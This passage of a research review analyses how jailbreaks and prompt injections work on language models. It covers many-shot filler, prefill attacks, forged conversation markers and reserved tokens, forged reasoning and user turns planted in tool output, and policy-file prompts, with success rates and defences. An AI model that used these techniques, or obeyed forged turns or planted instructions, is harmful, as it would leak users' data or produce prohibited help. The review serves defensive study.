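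In much shorter prompts, harmless filler often worked best. On Llama 3.1 8B, the medium harmful dialogues never exceeded 10%, while ordinary dialogues of about the same length reached 22% and essays 44%, at about 8,000 tokens. A single long harmful dialogue did reach 30%. On Llama 3.1 70B, eight ordinary dialogues reached 90%, against 4% for eight harmful ones of about the same length. Eight dialogues come to only about 2,000 tokens, so extreme length wasn't what weakened the model there.

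The opening instruction probably contributed a lot to these results. All the figures so far come from prompts that began with a hostile instruction falsely telling the model that its restrictions were off. Kim and colleagues also ran the harmful dialogues under an ordinary instruction to be a helpful chatbot. The models resisted almost everything until the prompt reached its full length, when the rate jumped to 92% on Qwen2.5 7B, 78% on Llama 3.1 70B and 22% on Qwen2.5 14B. It stayed below 5% on the other three. They report results for the harmless and meaningless filler only under the hostile instruction, so their result shows that such text can help an explicit jailbreak work, but not that mock Latin can jailbreak a model by itself.

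The jump at full length may also partly reflect judging errors. GPT-4o judged the answers, with instructions that an answer agreeing to the request was probably harmful. It matched the labels on 96% of a test set of question-and-answer pairs. But a model near the limit of its context window may give a confused answer that neither refuses nor helps, and a judge that looks for agreement may count that as a success.

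The results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the only commercial model in the study, were closer to what the pattern explanation predicts. The attack succeeded 31% of the time with 512 different harmful dialogues, compared with about 14% when the request had no dialogues before it. It succeeded 3% of the time with harmless dialogues repeated to make 512, and less than 1% with the longest series of essays.

### Why the studies disagree

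Two studies of Llama 3.1 8B, one by Dai and Patel and the other by Kim and colleagues, got opposite results. Dai and Patel found that harmful dialogues weakened the model and harmless ones protected it, while Kim and colleagues found that harmless dialogues worked at least as well as harmful ones for jailbreaking it. The most obvious difference is that Kim and colleagues used a hostile instruction, under which an ordinary dialogue may serve as an example of the assistant accepting the new rules. Dai and Patel also placed their dialogues as earlier turns of a conversation, while Kim and colleagues wrote theirs out as labelled text.

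Safety training may also explain why harmless dialogues can work better than harmful ones. Kim and colleagues found that, as expected, harmful dialogues were more effective than harmless ones on Llama 3.1 8B before instruction tuning, but they were less effective afterward. Meta reported that it had trained Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot jailbreaking. That training may have taught the model to refuse harmful requests that follow many harmful dialogues, but not those that follow many harmless ones.

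In the Haystack study, Shah and colleagues compared many-shot prompts with an attack that had no harmful examples and no hostile instruction. The attack put the request first, followed by long, innocuous passages on the same topic. Its success rate rose from 24% to 59% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 24% to 43% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 23% to 29% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but fell from 58% to 55% on Mistral 7B. The effect was much smaller when they replaced the passages with unrelated web-page code, though they made this comparison only on Llama.

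So mock Latin was enough in one study, while random text did little in the other. Three differences could reconcile them.

- **The instruction.** A prompt that already pushes the model to comply may need only something to weaken its resistance, and almost any text might do that. Without such a push, the filler has to do more. Passages on the same topic can make a harmful request look like part of a lesson, which mock Latin can't.
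- **The position of the request.** Shah and colleagues varied it in a 20,000-token prompt and found the attack strongest with the request at the beginning and much weaker with it at the end. Kim and colleagues always put it at the end. That may be one reason why their models held out for so long under the ordinary instruction.
- **The requests.** Kim and colleagues kept only requests that models had refused, whereas Llama 3.1 8B already answered about a quarter of the Haystack requests with no filler at all. Borderline requests are probably easier to tip over.

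Shah and colleagues suggest that only relevant text distracts a model from the harmful request, because the model spreads its attention over relevant text and largely ignores the rest. *Attention Slipping* gives this some support, since attention to the harmful request fell as attacks became more successful. But this happened with several kinds of jailbreak, including ones that don't rely on length, so the drop in attention may be a sign of a successful attack rather than its cause.

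Agents add a further complication because they accumulate text as they work through long tasks. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models multi-step tasks with software tools and padded the prompts with random tokens, in some cases 200,000 or more. The refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40% for OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-nano, but fell from about 80% to either 10% or 40% for xAI's Grok 4 Fast (the paper's abstract and results section disagree). GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout. If length weakened safety behaviour in general, refusal rates should have moved in the same direction across these models.

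Grok 4 Fast refused less often but did not become more dangerous. At 200,000 tokens it failed even the harmless tasks, and its score fell to zero. Shah and colleagues saw a milder version of this on Mistral. A study that counts only refusals would report both models as less safe.

The choice of measure also explains part of the apparent conflict with Anil's results. Kim and colleagues found that the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers on Llama 3.1 8B fell steadily as they added dialogues, while the success rate stayed close to zero. The power law can therefore hold on a model even when the attack almost never succeeds.

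The evidence is against the idea that length alone explains why these jailbreaks work. Two prompts of equal length can have very different effects, and adding harmless text can make a model safer. But extra text, even if meaningless, does make some models refuse less reliably. The size of this effect depends on the instruction, the position of the request and the model's training.

### Does the context act like fine-tuning?

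The fine-tuning explanation comes from Chen and colleagues, who argue that the drift of a harmful request's activations towards those of harmless prompts is what training on the examples would produce. In ordinary fine-tuning, a developer computes how each weight should change to make a given answer more likely and then moves all the weights a small step in that direction. Suppose that reading N harmful examples has the effect of one such step. If the step is small, the activations for a request x become approximately

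Z*(x) ≈ Z(x) − (η/N) × Σ ∇Z(x) · ∇Lᵢ

Z(x) denotes the activations without the examples, and η is the step size. Lᵢ measures how unlikely the harmful answer in example i is under the model, and ∇ is the rate of change with respect to the weights. Each example pushes the activations in the direction that training on it would, and the total shift is the average push over all N examples times the step size.

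Chen and colleagues say in one place that they prove the equivalence and in another call it an interpretation. "Interpretation" is the right word, because the formula is a first-order approximation and because the derivation assumes that the examples act like a training step, then works out what such a step would do. That assumption needs separate support.

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves an exact result, but a weaker one than the claim that examples in a prompt act like training. For a single transformer block, one can delete the context from a prompt, adjust one of the block's weight matrices, and get exactly the same output. The adjustment is different for every token of the request, and the model never computes it. The result holds for any prompt, including one without examples, and for a model with random weights, so it can't by itself show that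 the adjustment resembles training on the examples. Dherin and colleagues point out that any sequence of weight changes can be rewritten as gradient descent, the standard training procedure, by choosing a suitable objective. They showed a match with a real training step only for a simplified form of attention with specially chosen weights. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the theorem to more realistic blocks but checked it only on simple regression tasks.

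The formula also fits poorly with two of the facts it should explain. It divides by N, so a hundred similar examples shift the activations no further than ten unless the step size grows with the number of examples. If it does, the small-step assumption is harder to defend. The formula sums over the examples, so their order should make no difference, but Dai and Patel found that order alone changed compliance by 13 to 35 points. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) made the same objection to the general theory. They compared in-context learning with gradient descent on LLaMA-7B, an early open model, and found that the two responded differently to the order of the examples and changed the model's output in different ways. They called the equivalence an open hypothesis. Training on one example at a time does depend on order,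 so this objection is stronger against the formula than against some other versions of the idea.

Drifting to the harmless side of the map also doesn't seem to be enough to produce a harmful answer. On Qwen2.5 7B, the requests had reached the harmless prompts by 16 examples, yet the attack still failed more than half the time with 32 or more. A useful test would be to replace the harmful examples with ordinary dialogues of the same length. If the requests drifted just as far, the cause of the drift would be length and not anything resembling harmful training.

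### What this means for detectors

A detector can look for harmful examples, for the layout of a conversation, or for length, and each explanation favours a different choice.

If models copy a pattern, or if the context acts like fine-tuning, then the harmful examples cause the jailbreak, and a detector that looks for them should catch the original many-shot attack. It would miss the filler of Kim and colleagues and the passages of Shah and colleagues, where only the request is harmful. The detector also shouldn't average over the whole prompt, because a mostly harmless prompt can still work. On OLMo and GPT-OSS, adding harmless dialogues weakened the attack little or not at all. The recency effect suggests giving extra weight to the text just before the request.

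None of the explanations requires the prompt to be laid out as a conversation. Essays containing no dialogue worked on some models, and the short attacks on GPT-5.4 recast the request as another kind of task. A model can also copy a layout without complying. When Dai and Patel began every example answer with the same neutral label, Llama 3.1 8B put that label on 87% of its refusals. A detector that looks for invented dialogues can therefore catch attackers who habitually use that format, but the format is not what weakens the model.

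Detecting these jailbreaks by prompt length makes sense only if they work because of their length rather than their examples. Even the evidence for that explanation includes effective prompts of about 2,000 tokens, or roughly five pages. A threshold low enough to catch them would also flag almost any report pasted in for a summary.

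## What happens when text imitates the markup of a conversation?

A many-shot prompt shows the model an invented assistant complying with other people's requests. An attacker can also falsify the current conversation, so that the model mistakes text it didn't write for its own, or a stranger's instructions for its user's. Someone with API access can often write the assistant's turns under a genuine role label, but someone who controls only a web page or an email has to forge the label in ordinary text.

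### Callers who write the assistant's lines

Many programming interfaces to language models don't store conversations between requests. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for the interface to the Claude models, describes the usual arrangement, in which the caller sends all the earlier turns with every request, up to 100,000 messages, and the model writes the next one. This lets developers shorten a long history or continue a conversation that began with another company's model, and the provider doesn't have to store anything. But the transcript the server receives includes no evidence that the conversation took place.

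The end of the transcript gives the caller the most control. If the last message belongs to the assistant, the model continues it instead of starting a new answer. Developers call this prefill. Anthropic's example is a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the sun, followed by an answer that breaks off at an opening bracket, so that the model only has to add a letter. In an older guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, Anthropic recommended the technique for skipping introductions, getting answers in a fixed data format and keeping a character consistent in role play.

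An attacker can use the same feature to begin the answer to a harmful request with a few words of agreement. A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it, so the start of an answer strongly affects the rest. If o stands for the opening words, then

P(harmful answer) = Σ P(o) × P(harmful answer | o)

where the sum runs over all possible openings. Refusal training mainly lowers P(o) for openings that agree to help. It probably shows the model far fewer answers that agree at first and then break off, in which case the second factor can stay high. A caller who supplies the opening no longer has to wait for the model to choose it.

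In November 2026, FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, tried this on Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model gave harmful help on 0.3% of requests when it wrote the opening of its answer itself, and on as many as 99.4% when the opening was supplied. If the most effective opening leads to harm 99.4% of the time, the model must write it unprompted in no more than about 0.3% of its answers, or the first figure would be higher. So the model resisted harmful requests almost entirely through how it began its answers.

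Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) point out in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that open-weight models support prefilling natively, yet earlier security testing had paid it little attention and concentrated on prompt wording and changes to the weights. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) describes an attack on another open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that relied partly on supplying the opening of the model's reply. A single fixed string worked for many different requests, so people with little skill could have reused it.

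### What a provider can check

Anthropic has withdrawn prefill from its newer models, which return an error when a request ends with a partial assistant message. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the change came with Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, Claude Fable 5 in June and Claude Haiku 5.5 in October. The notes give no reason. Safety is a plausible one, but Anthropic had others. A week before Opus 4.6 came out, a feature that fixes the format of an answer left its test phase, replacing one of the main legitimate uses of prefill. Prefill also fits badly with a model that reasons before it answers.

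Some Claude models reject prefills, in which the caller supplies the opening of the model's answer, but Anthropic allows one exception. When a safety filter stops a Claude model partway through an answer, the server can issue a code that permits a single prefill, so that a second Claude model can continue from the unfinished text. By default, the server refuses the code after five minutes or if the request doesn't match the original. The caller may add only the part of the answer that the first model had already sent, so Anthropic knows where the prefill came from.

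Withdrawing prefill stops callers from writing the start of the current answer. They can still invent earlier turns, including ones where the assistant agreed to help with something harmful, and then add a new request. To prevent that, a provider has to know which assistant turns the model actually wrote.

The provider could store the conversation itself. Anthropic began testing this on 2 November 2026 under the name "message threads". The server keeps the history, and each later request contains only the new messages. Anthropic presents threads as a way to make requests smaller and faster. They are optional, so a caller can still send the history with each request.

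Alternatively, the provider could sign what its model produces, so that the server can detect any change. Anthropic has built a similar check for its models' reasoning, which the interface returns in encrypted blocks and the caller sends back with the next request. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the server now compares everything before a block (the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the messages) with what was there when the model produced it. If anything differs, the request fails unless the developer has chosen to have the server drop the affected blocks. The check covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but on four slightly older models it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026.

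Anthropic introduced the check to prevent distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's outputs. A user could edit the text before an encrypted block to get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it. The check does little against invented conversations, because a history with no reasoning blocks gives the server nothing to compare. Anthropic's developer guide of the same title, *Preserved thinking*, explains that a turn written by another company's model can be added as ordinary text without invalidating Claude's earlier reasoning.

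Anthropic also signs one kind of text. *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes a feature that summarises a long conversation and returns a signed summary for the caller to send in place of the original messages. In principle, a provider could sign every assistant turn and reject unsigned ones. That would block invented turns sent under genuine labels, but it would also break software that edits or imports histories. Even the narrower check on reasoning has forced some developers to change their code. An attacker could still write the same dialogues as text inside a single user message.

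None of these checks protects an open-weight model, because they run on the provider's server. Somebody who downloads the weights runs their own server and can write anything after the marker that opens the assistant's message. A company that hosts an open model could add checks, but anyone it turned away could download the same weights. FAR.AI also notes that a developer cannot patch copies already downloaded.

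The protection would therefore have to be in the weights. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed hacking-related material from two phases of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. The released model scored 81.0% on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a test version trained without such measures scored 90.5%. A supplied opening can't bring out knowledge that a model never acquired, so this kind of protection should still work against prefill. But a loss of 9.5 points leaves most of the ability in place, and the measures covered only hacking.

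### What a forged marker carries

An attacker who controls only the text of one message, or one page that an agent will read, can't add a turn to the conversation, but they can write text that imitates the end of the current message and the start of a more trusted one. *ChatInject* (Chang and colleagues, 2026), as cited by Zhan and colleagues, found that imitating the model's own template raised the success rate of planted instructions from 5.18% to 32.05% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that runs agents through multi-step tasks with attacks hidden in the tools' output.

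A marker could cause this effect through its visible text, a short string of characters that looks like a tag, or through its reserved token. A model represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. The vector of a reserved marker token appears at every genuine message boundary in the model's conversation training, and almost nowhere else. In most experiments the visible text and the reserved token change together, so it is unclear which of them the model responds to.

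Zhan and colleagues compared forged markers that reach the model as reserved tokens with the same markers as ordinary tokens. They took planted instructions from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an agent reads a poisoned tool result and may then call a tool that the attacker named. Some of these instructions tell the agent to call a harmful tool, and others tell it to steal the user's data. Zhan and colleagues prepared both versions of each case with identical characters.

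Splitting the markers also lengthens the prompt, by 7 to 33 tokens, and that alone might change a model's behaviour. To control for this, the team made a third version that kept the reserved tokens but split some ordinary words elsewhere in the tool's output, until the total matched. The measure of interest is

Δ = success rate with reserved tokens − success rate with ordinary tokens

at equal length. The extra tokens made almost no difference by themselves, so nearly all of Δ comes from the reserved tokens. Zhan and colleagues ran each configuration three to five times, and counted a gap only if it was statistically significant in every run.

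On Llama 3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B, Δ was between 39 and 66 percentage points. The gap also appeared in AgentDojo's longer tasks. On these models, then, much of the attack's power depends on how the server tokenizes the text, which the attacker doesn't choose.

Qwen3-8B was the exception, with a gap of only 8 points. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning the model writes out before it acts, in which it can recognise the forged turn from the visible text and treat it as real. When they suppressed the reasoning, the gap widened to 50 points. Reasoning thus helped the attacker here, whereas the o1 models resisted many-shot examples better the longer they reasoned. The mathematical tasks given to the o1 models marked the part of the prompt to ignore, but Qwen3-8B had to decide for itself which text to trust and decided wrongly.

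The exception also explains an earlier result that supported the opposite conclusion. Deng and colleagues (2026) split role markers into single characters on Qwen3-8B and found that the probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. They concluded that the tag-like text matters and the reserved token doesn't. Zhan and colleagues object that a probability already at 100% has almost no room to show an effect, and that Deng and colleagues tested the only one of these four model families in which the text accounts for most of the effect.

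The token's authority likely comes from conversation training. In every pair of base and conversation-trained models that Zhan and colleagues tested, the conversation-trained version preferred reserved markers more strongly. The training that teaches a model to respect message boundaries also strengthens the influence of anything that passes for one.

### The tokenizer setting and its gaps

The obvious defence is to ensure that text from users and tools is never encoded as reserved tokens. Hugging Face's tokenizers have an option that does this by encoding the strings for special tokens as ordinary text. It adds almost no overhead, and an operator can estimate how much it helps by running the same attacks with and without it.

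The option covers only the tokens that a model's configuration file declares special, and many files leave out the markers that enclose a tool's output, even though those markers are often single vocabulary entries with their own learned vectors. Zhan and colleagues found 67 distinct tokenizer configurations among the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face. In 33 of them, used by 255 of the 400 models, the option left the tool markers intact. An agent reads text from strangers between these markers, and the gap between reserved and ordinary encoding persisted there too. An operator who switches the option on may therefore wrongly believe that it protects tool output.

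Even a complete tokenizer configuration would leave a weaker form of the attack. Zhan and colleagues traced the effect to the single vector at the marker's position. Averaging the vectors of the ordinary tokens that spell out the marker didn't reproduce the effect, but on Llama 3.1 the vector of the nearest ordinary token did. A simulated attacker who searched for substitutes found ordinary tokens with vectors close to the marker's on three of the four model families. No tokenizer setting can exclude ordinary tokens, because people need them to write.

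### Text that sounds like another speaker

Some attacks forge no markers. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify a speaker mainly by how the text sounds. They tested this with the reasoning that some models write in a separate marked block before they answer. A model has good grounds to trust its own conclusions, so they invented reasoning in the target model's style, arguing that the request was acceptable, and placed it in a user's message or on a web page. If the model identified speakers by the markers, it would treat that reasoning as an outsider's opinion.

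Researchers tested six OpenAI models on the 313 harmful requests in the public benchmark StrongREJECT. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded between 0% and 4% of the time. With forged reasoning, the success rate rose above 80% on o4-mini and the two open gpt-oss models, and to between 17% and 52% on the three GPT-5 models. In a second test, an agent with access to a file of passwords and keys had to summarise a web page containing a planted order to upload the file. The order alone worked in 0% to 2% of attempts on every model except the smallest open one, where it worked in 26%. With forged reasoning attached, it worked in 56% to 70% of attempts.

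Two variations help explain the result. Ye and colleagues first replaced the arguments in the forged reasoning with absurd ones, such as a permission that depended on the user's clothes. The success rate was 60%, against 63% for plausible arguments, so success hardly depended on whether the argument made sense. Then they had another model rephrase the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the target model's typical phrasing. The rate fell from 61% to 10%. Rewriting could have changed more than style, for instance how clearly the text reads, but such a large drop is hard to explain if the models were relying on the labels to tell who wrote the text.

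Ye and colleagues also trained a linear probe (a simple classifier on a model's internal activations) to tell five roles apart, using passages of ordinary web text, each wrapped in the markers of every role. Because the passages were identical across roles, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening on gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. This was 83% with all the markers removed and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in a user's markers. In that last case, the probe gave the reasoning a 2% probability of being the user's text. On this model, the style of the text outweighed its markers almost completely.

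The probe's readings also tracked the outcome of attacks. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data through a planted user command, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe showed the least confusion to 70% where it showed the most. This is a correlation, but the readings came before the model wrote anything, so they can't be a by-product of its answer.

Ye and colleagues go further and conclude that the boundary between roles doesn't exist in a model's internal representations. That is probably too strong a claim about all models, since some later ones respond to style much less than gpt-oss-20b does.

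### How often a forged user passes for a real one

In October 2026, Edelman and colleagues tested attacks in which the planted text sounded like a user and carried imitation markers. The markers never became reserved tokens, so the safeguard that Zhan and colleagues examined was working throughout.

Edelman and colleagues compared each forged request with a genuine one, because there are tasks a model wouldn't or couldn't do for anybody. For each model, they drew more than a hundred random pairs of tasks from the office-work part of AgentDojo. In the control, the user asked for the first task and, after the agent finished it, for the attacker's task. In the test, the user asked only for the first task, and the attacker's task appeared inside a tool's output as a forged message from the user. The ratio of the rates at which the agent did the attacker's task in the test and in the control shows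 how closely the forgery matched a real user's request.

| Model (highest ratio first, figures rounded) | Ratio | Forged user asks | Real user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 104% | 30% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 45% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96% | 48% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 62% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66% | 43% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 22% | 35% |

Claude Opus 5 carried out fewer than a third of the planted tasks, which would look fairly safe without the control. But it did no more for its real user, so its caution concerned the tasks and not the speaker. Edelman and colleagues attribute the excess over 100% to chance. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 did distinguish between the two users to some extent, and carried out roughly a third fewer tasks for the forged one. Opus 5 is newer than Opus 4.8, so this ability didn't simply improve from one release to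 the next.

The second test almost entirely removed harm as a factor. Edelman and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write 24 tasks in five settings, such as managing a calendar or setting a thermostat, and drew both the user's and the attacker's tasks from this pool, so a model couldn't tell them apart by their content. The forged requests succeeded every time on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, in 98.8% of cases on Claude Sonnet 5 and in 98.5% on Gemini 3.5 Flash. The success rate was lowest on Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 72.5%, although in AgentDojo forged requests had worked on that model nearly as well as requests from a real user.

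These figures are for tools that pass on the attacker's text unchanged. Real tools often return data in a format that escapes some characters, replacing line breaks or quotation marks with codes. AgentDojo does this by default. With its default format, the ratio for GPT-5.4 was still 86.6%, but the attack didn't succeed on Claude Opus 5. With another common format that also escapes characters, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Claude Opus 5. Escaping blocked the attack in only one of the four combinations of model and format, so it isn't a reliable defense.

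Zhan and colleagues found that forged markers lose much of their power without reserved tokens. They measured how much a reserved token adds to one fixed forgery on four open-weight model families, whereas Edelman and colleagues measured how often a forgery without such tokens works on commercial models when it also imitates the way users write. The results seem to conflict, but they are compatible if a model combines several clues about the speaker, so that losing one weakens the attack and a good imitation of the others can make up for it.

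### Style and structure as separate clues

To find out which clues matter to which models, Edelman and colleagues stopped asking models to act and instead asked them who had spoken. They gave a model a conversation and a snippet that occurred in it exactly once, then asked whether the message containing the snippet was a tool result.

Two kinds of trick conversation separated style from structure as clues to who is speaking. The first packed the contents of several consecutive real messages into a single message with no imitation markers, so that part of a tool's output read like another speaker and only the style was misleading. The second filled every message with random text from the internet, which gave no hint of the speaker, and put imitation markers inside, so only the structure was misleading. For each model, several forms of imitation marker were tried and the most effective was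 reported.

Fake structure fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash but misleading style hardly ever did, while misleading style fooled GPT-5.4 more often than fake structure did. Ye and colleagues' account, in which style is the deciding clue, therefore fits GPT-5.4 better. Edelman and colleagues warn that the answers depended on how they worded the question, and that a model may use different clues in different situations. The test is better evidence that models use both clues than of how much any model relies on each.

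Reading the role name after the last real special token is the only rule that is always right, but almost no model seemed to rely on it. The table compares it with two imperfect rules.

| How the model identifies the speaker | Ordinary conversation | Misleading style | Fake markers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the style of the text | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| By the last marker, real or fake | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
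| By the last real marker | Right | Right | Right | Right |

An attack that combines style and fake markers defeats both imperfect rules, which would explain why it worked on every model tested.

### Why training against one clue barely helps with the other

Developers train models to resist planted instructions. Edelman and colleagues used a toy model to show how such training can fix one weakness and expose another. Their model was a two-layer transformer that read sequences of meaningless tokens. The tokens in "user" and "tool" messages came from different distributions, which stood in for style, and the model had to produce one kind of response after a user message and another after a tool message.

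The model was trained in three stages modelled on the training of real systems. In the first, 90% of sequences had no markers, and the other 10% had markers made of ordinary tokens, as raw text from the web might. The second stage used tidy conversations with special tokens. In the third, half of the conversations contained a message in the wrong speaker's style, and the model had to respond according to the true label.

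After the second stage, the model handled ordinary conversations almost perfectly and ignored fake markers, but misleading style and the combined attack both worked against it. Its attention (a measure of which earlier tokens it draws on) went almost entirely to the words of the latest message. The third stage removed the weakness to style. The model now attended to role names, but it accepted them after fake markers as readily as after real ones, so fake markers became effective and the combined attack worked nearly as well as before.

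A version of the model that the researchers constructed by hand shows why training doesn't correct this. Slightly simplified, it identifies the last speaker from a score that is positive for a user and negative for a tool:

score = (1 − w) × style + w × label

The style term averages log(p/q) over the words of the message, where p is a word's probability in a user's message and q its probability in a tool's. A word that is four times as common in users' messages as in tools' contributes log 4, or about 1.4. The label term is +1 if the role name after the last marker is "user" and −1 if it is "tool". The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. Another setting, η, controls how much a fake marker counts, from 0, where the model ignores it, to 1, where the model treats it as real.

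Suppose a tool's output contains text in a user's style. With w at 0, the score is positive, and the model wrongly responds as if to its user. The third stage of training penalises this, and raising w corrects it. But the second and third stages contain no fake markers, so a model with η = 0 and one with η = 1 give identical answers on all of that data, and training on it doesn't favour the safe one. Edelman and colleagues don't prove that real training reaches the unsafe setting. The trained toy model did, probably because the first stage had taught it to read markers made of ordinary tokens.

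They checked the idea on the open model Qwen3.5-27B, using the question about who had spoken. Before fine-tuning, both kinds of trick fooled it every time. They fine-tuned one copy on conversations with misleading style and another on conversations with fake markers, then tested both on tricks that neither had seen. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Original | Trained on misleading style | Trained on fake markers |
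|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Misleading style | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Fakes of Qwen's own markers | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Fakes of other markers | 0 | 36.2 | 100 |

Each copy became perfect at the kind of trick it was trained on, including new examples, but almost nothing carried over to the other kind. The only transfer was the 36.2% on fakes of other systems' markers, and the copy trained on style still failed on imitations of Qwen's own. These figures come from one model answering questions about authorship, not an agent deciding whether to act, so they may not carry over exactly to commercial systems. But they suggest how a newer model could do much better on standard tests of planted instructions, most of which use persuasive wording, while still failing to catch a forged turn.

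Edelman and colleagues accept that developers may solve these particular attacks by adding examples of them to the training data, but they doubt that this would teach the correct rule, because a model could again learn something that merely fits the new examples. They propose comparing the server's existing information about which messages really came from a tool with what linear probes read from the model's activations.

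## Why would a prompt laid out like a policy file override a model's training?

In some jailbreaks, the attacker writes an ordinary user message, without forging a marker or another speaker's turn, but lays it out like a configuration or policy file, with labelled fields and lists of what the assistant may do. Developers write real files like this. A shop might give its chatbot a page of settings telling it to answer in Spanish, handle only orders and returns, and never promise a delivery date. The chatbot should follow these settings because they arrive in a system or developer message. If a customer pastes in the same page, it has only a customer's authority. The attacker hopes the model will treat the text as rules because of how it looks.

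### The evidence for "Policy Puppetry"

In April 2025, the security firm HiddenLayer announced the best-known case, which it named Policy Puppetry. McCauley, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs*, reported that a prompt template resembling a policy file had drawn prohibited content from 21 models from eight providers, though three of the models needed "minor adjustments".

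The evidence for this is a table with a "Yes" beside each model. HiddenLayer gave no success rates, number of attempts or results for the same requests without the template, so the table doesn't show how reliable the attack was. A "Yes" could mean that the prompt works nearly every time or that it worked once in fifty tries. HiddenLayer also sells software that detects such prompts, and its post ends by recommending it. SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack* repeated the firm's statements without any independent test. The firm did publish the prompt, so other people could check it, and I see no reason to think the results were made up.

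It also doesn't show what the layout contributed. The universal template combined the layout with role-play and disguised spelling, which attackers were already using separately. For the three models that needed adjustments (OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro), the firm changed the wording of the harmful request, so the layout wasn't enough on those models. In one demonstration, a policy-style message without role-play or disguised spelling got a healthcare chatbot to give medical advice that its developer had forbidden. But that message also specified how the answer should be worded, and it overrode a developer's rule, which may be easier to override than refusal training.

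### Three explanations, and how to test them

One possibility is that models have learned to obey structured instructions from developers. Providers train models to prioritize instructions from higher-ranking roles. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that ordinary training conversations reinforce this by accident, because the assistant in them almost always follows the system message. If many system messages look like lists of settings, a model might learn to follow anything that looks like one. This last step is conjecture, because the paper's argument is about labelled roles, not layout.

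Refusal training may also have covered mostly conversational prose. A model trained to refuse harmful questions written as sentences might not recognise the same question as a field in a file, even if it interprets the file correctly.

The third explanation is that the model treats text as coming from whatever source the text names. Ye and colleagues wrote 212 templates around the same instruction to upload a private file, and 24% of them stated in plain words that the instruction came from the user. When the researchers ranked the templates by how strongly the model's activations represented the instruction as a user's text, these made up all of the top 5%. A prompt laid out like a policy file might gain a developer's authority in the same way, but the researchers tested only claims that text came from the user, and only on open models.

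A researcher could distinguish between the three explanations by rewriting one harmful request in several ways and comparing how often the model complies with each version. The table shows how compliance would differ from that for a plain request if only one explanation were correct.

| Version of the request | Models obey structured rules | Refusals cover mainly prose | Models believe claimed sources |
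|---|---|---|---|
| A data record with no rules and no claimed author | No change | More compliance | No change |
| Structured rules with no claimed author | More compliance | More compliance | No change |
| Prose that claims to come from the developer | No change | No change | More compliance |

A full policy-style prompt has all these features, so its success would fit any of the explanations. A comparison of different versions of the prompt would also need to keep length and position in the context the same, because Ye and colleagues found that the earlier a text appeared, the more strongly the model represented it as a system message. They also found that inserting genuine system markers had no effect.

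### What experiments on format have found

Even asking for a list can make a model less likely to refuse a harmful request. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) took 2,134 harmful requests from seven public benchmarks and removed the words that only specified the style of the answer, such as "create a list of". Of 36 models, 32 complied more often with the original requests than with the shortened ones. Removing those words can leave a bare phrase that doesn't ask for anything, which may account for part of the gap. But the effect also appeared in a separate experiment in which the researchers added style patterns.

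Xiao and colleagues then found that the style patterns that helped the attacker were more common in the OLMo models' public training data than the ones that didn't. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless instructions, in versions that asked for lists or for poems. Each version made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests in the style used in its fine-tuning. Adding a few safety examples in the same styles prevented this.

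These results change the second explanation somewhat, since a familiar format can also weaken refusals. It may be enough that the model has seen the format often in helpful exchanges and seldom in refusals. Configuration files probably fit that description, but Xiao and colleagues tested lists and poems, not XML or JSON, the usual formats for such files.

The answer format also matters. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, took 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking and rewrote them as open questions. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B refused some of the open questions but almost never refused when they had to pick a letter. This held even for questions that Llama had refused in more than half of its open-ended attempts. The instruction to answer with a letter caused the drop, and it had the same effect in the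 system message as in the user's. This format therefore suppressed refusals without imitating an authority.

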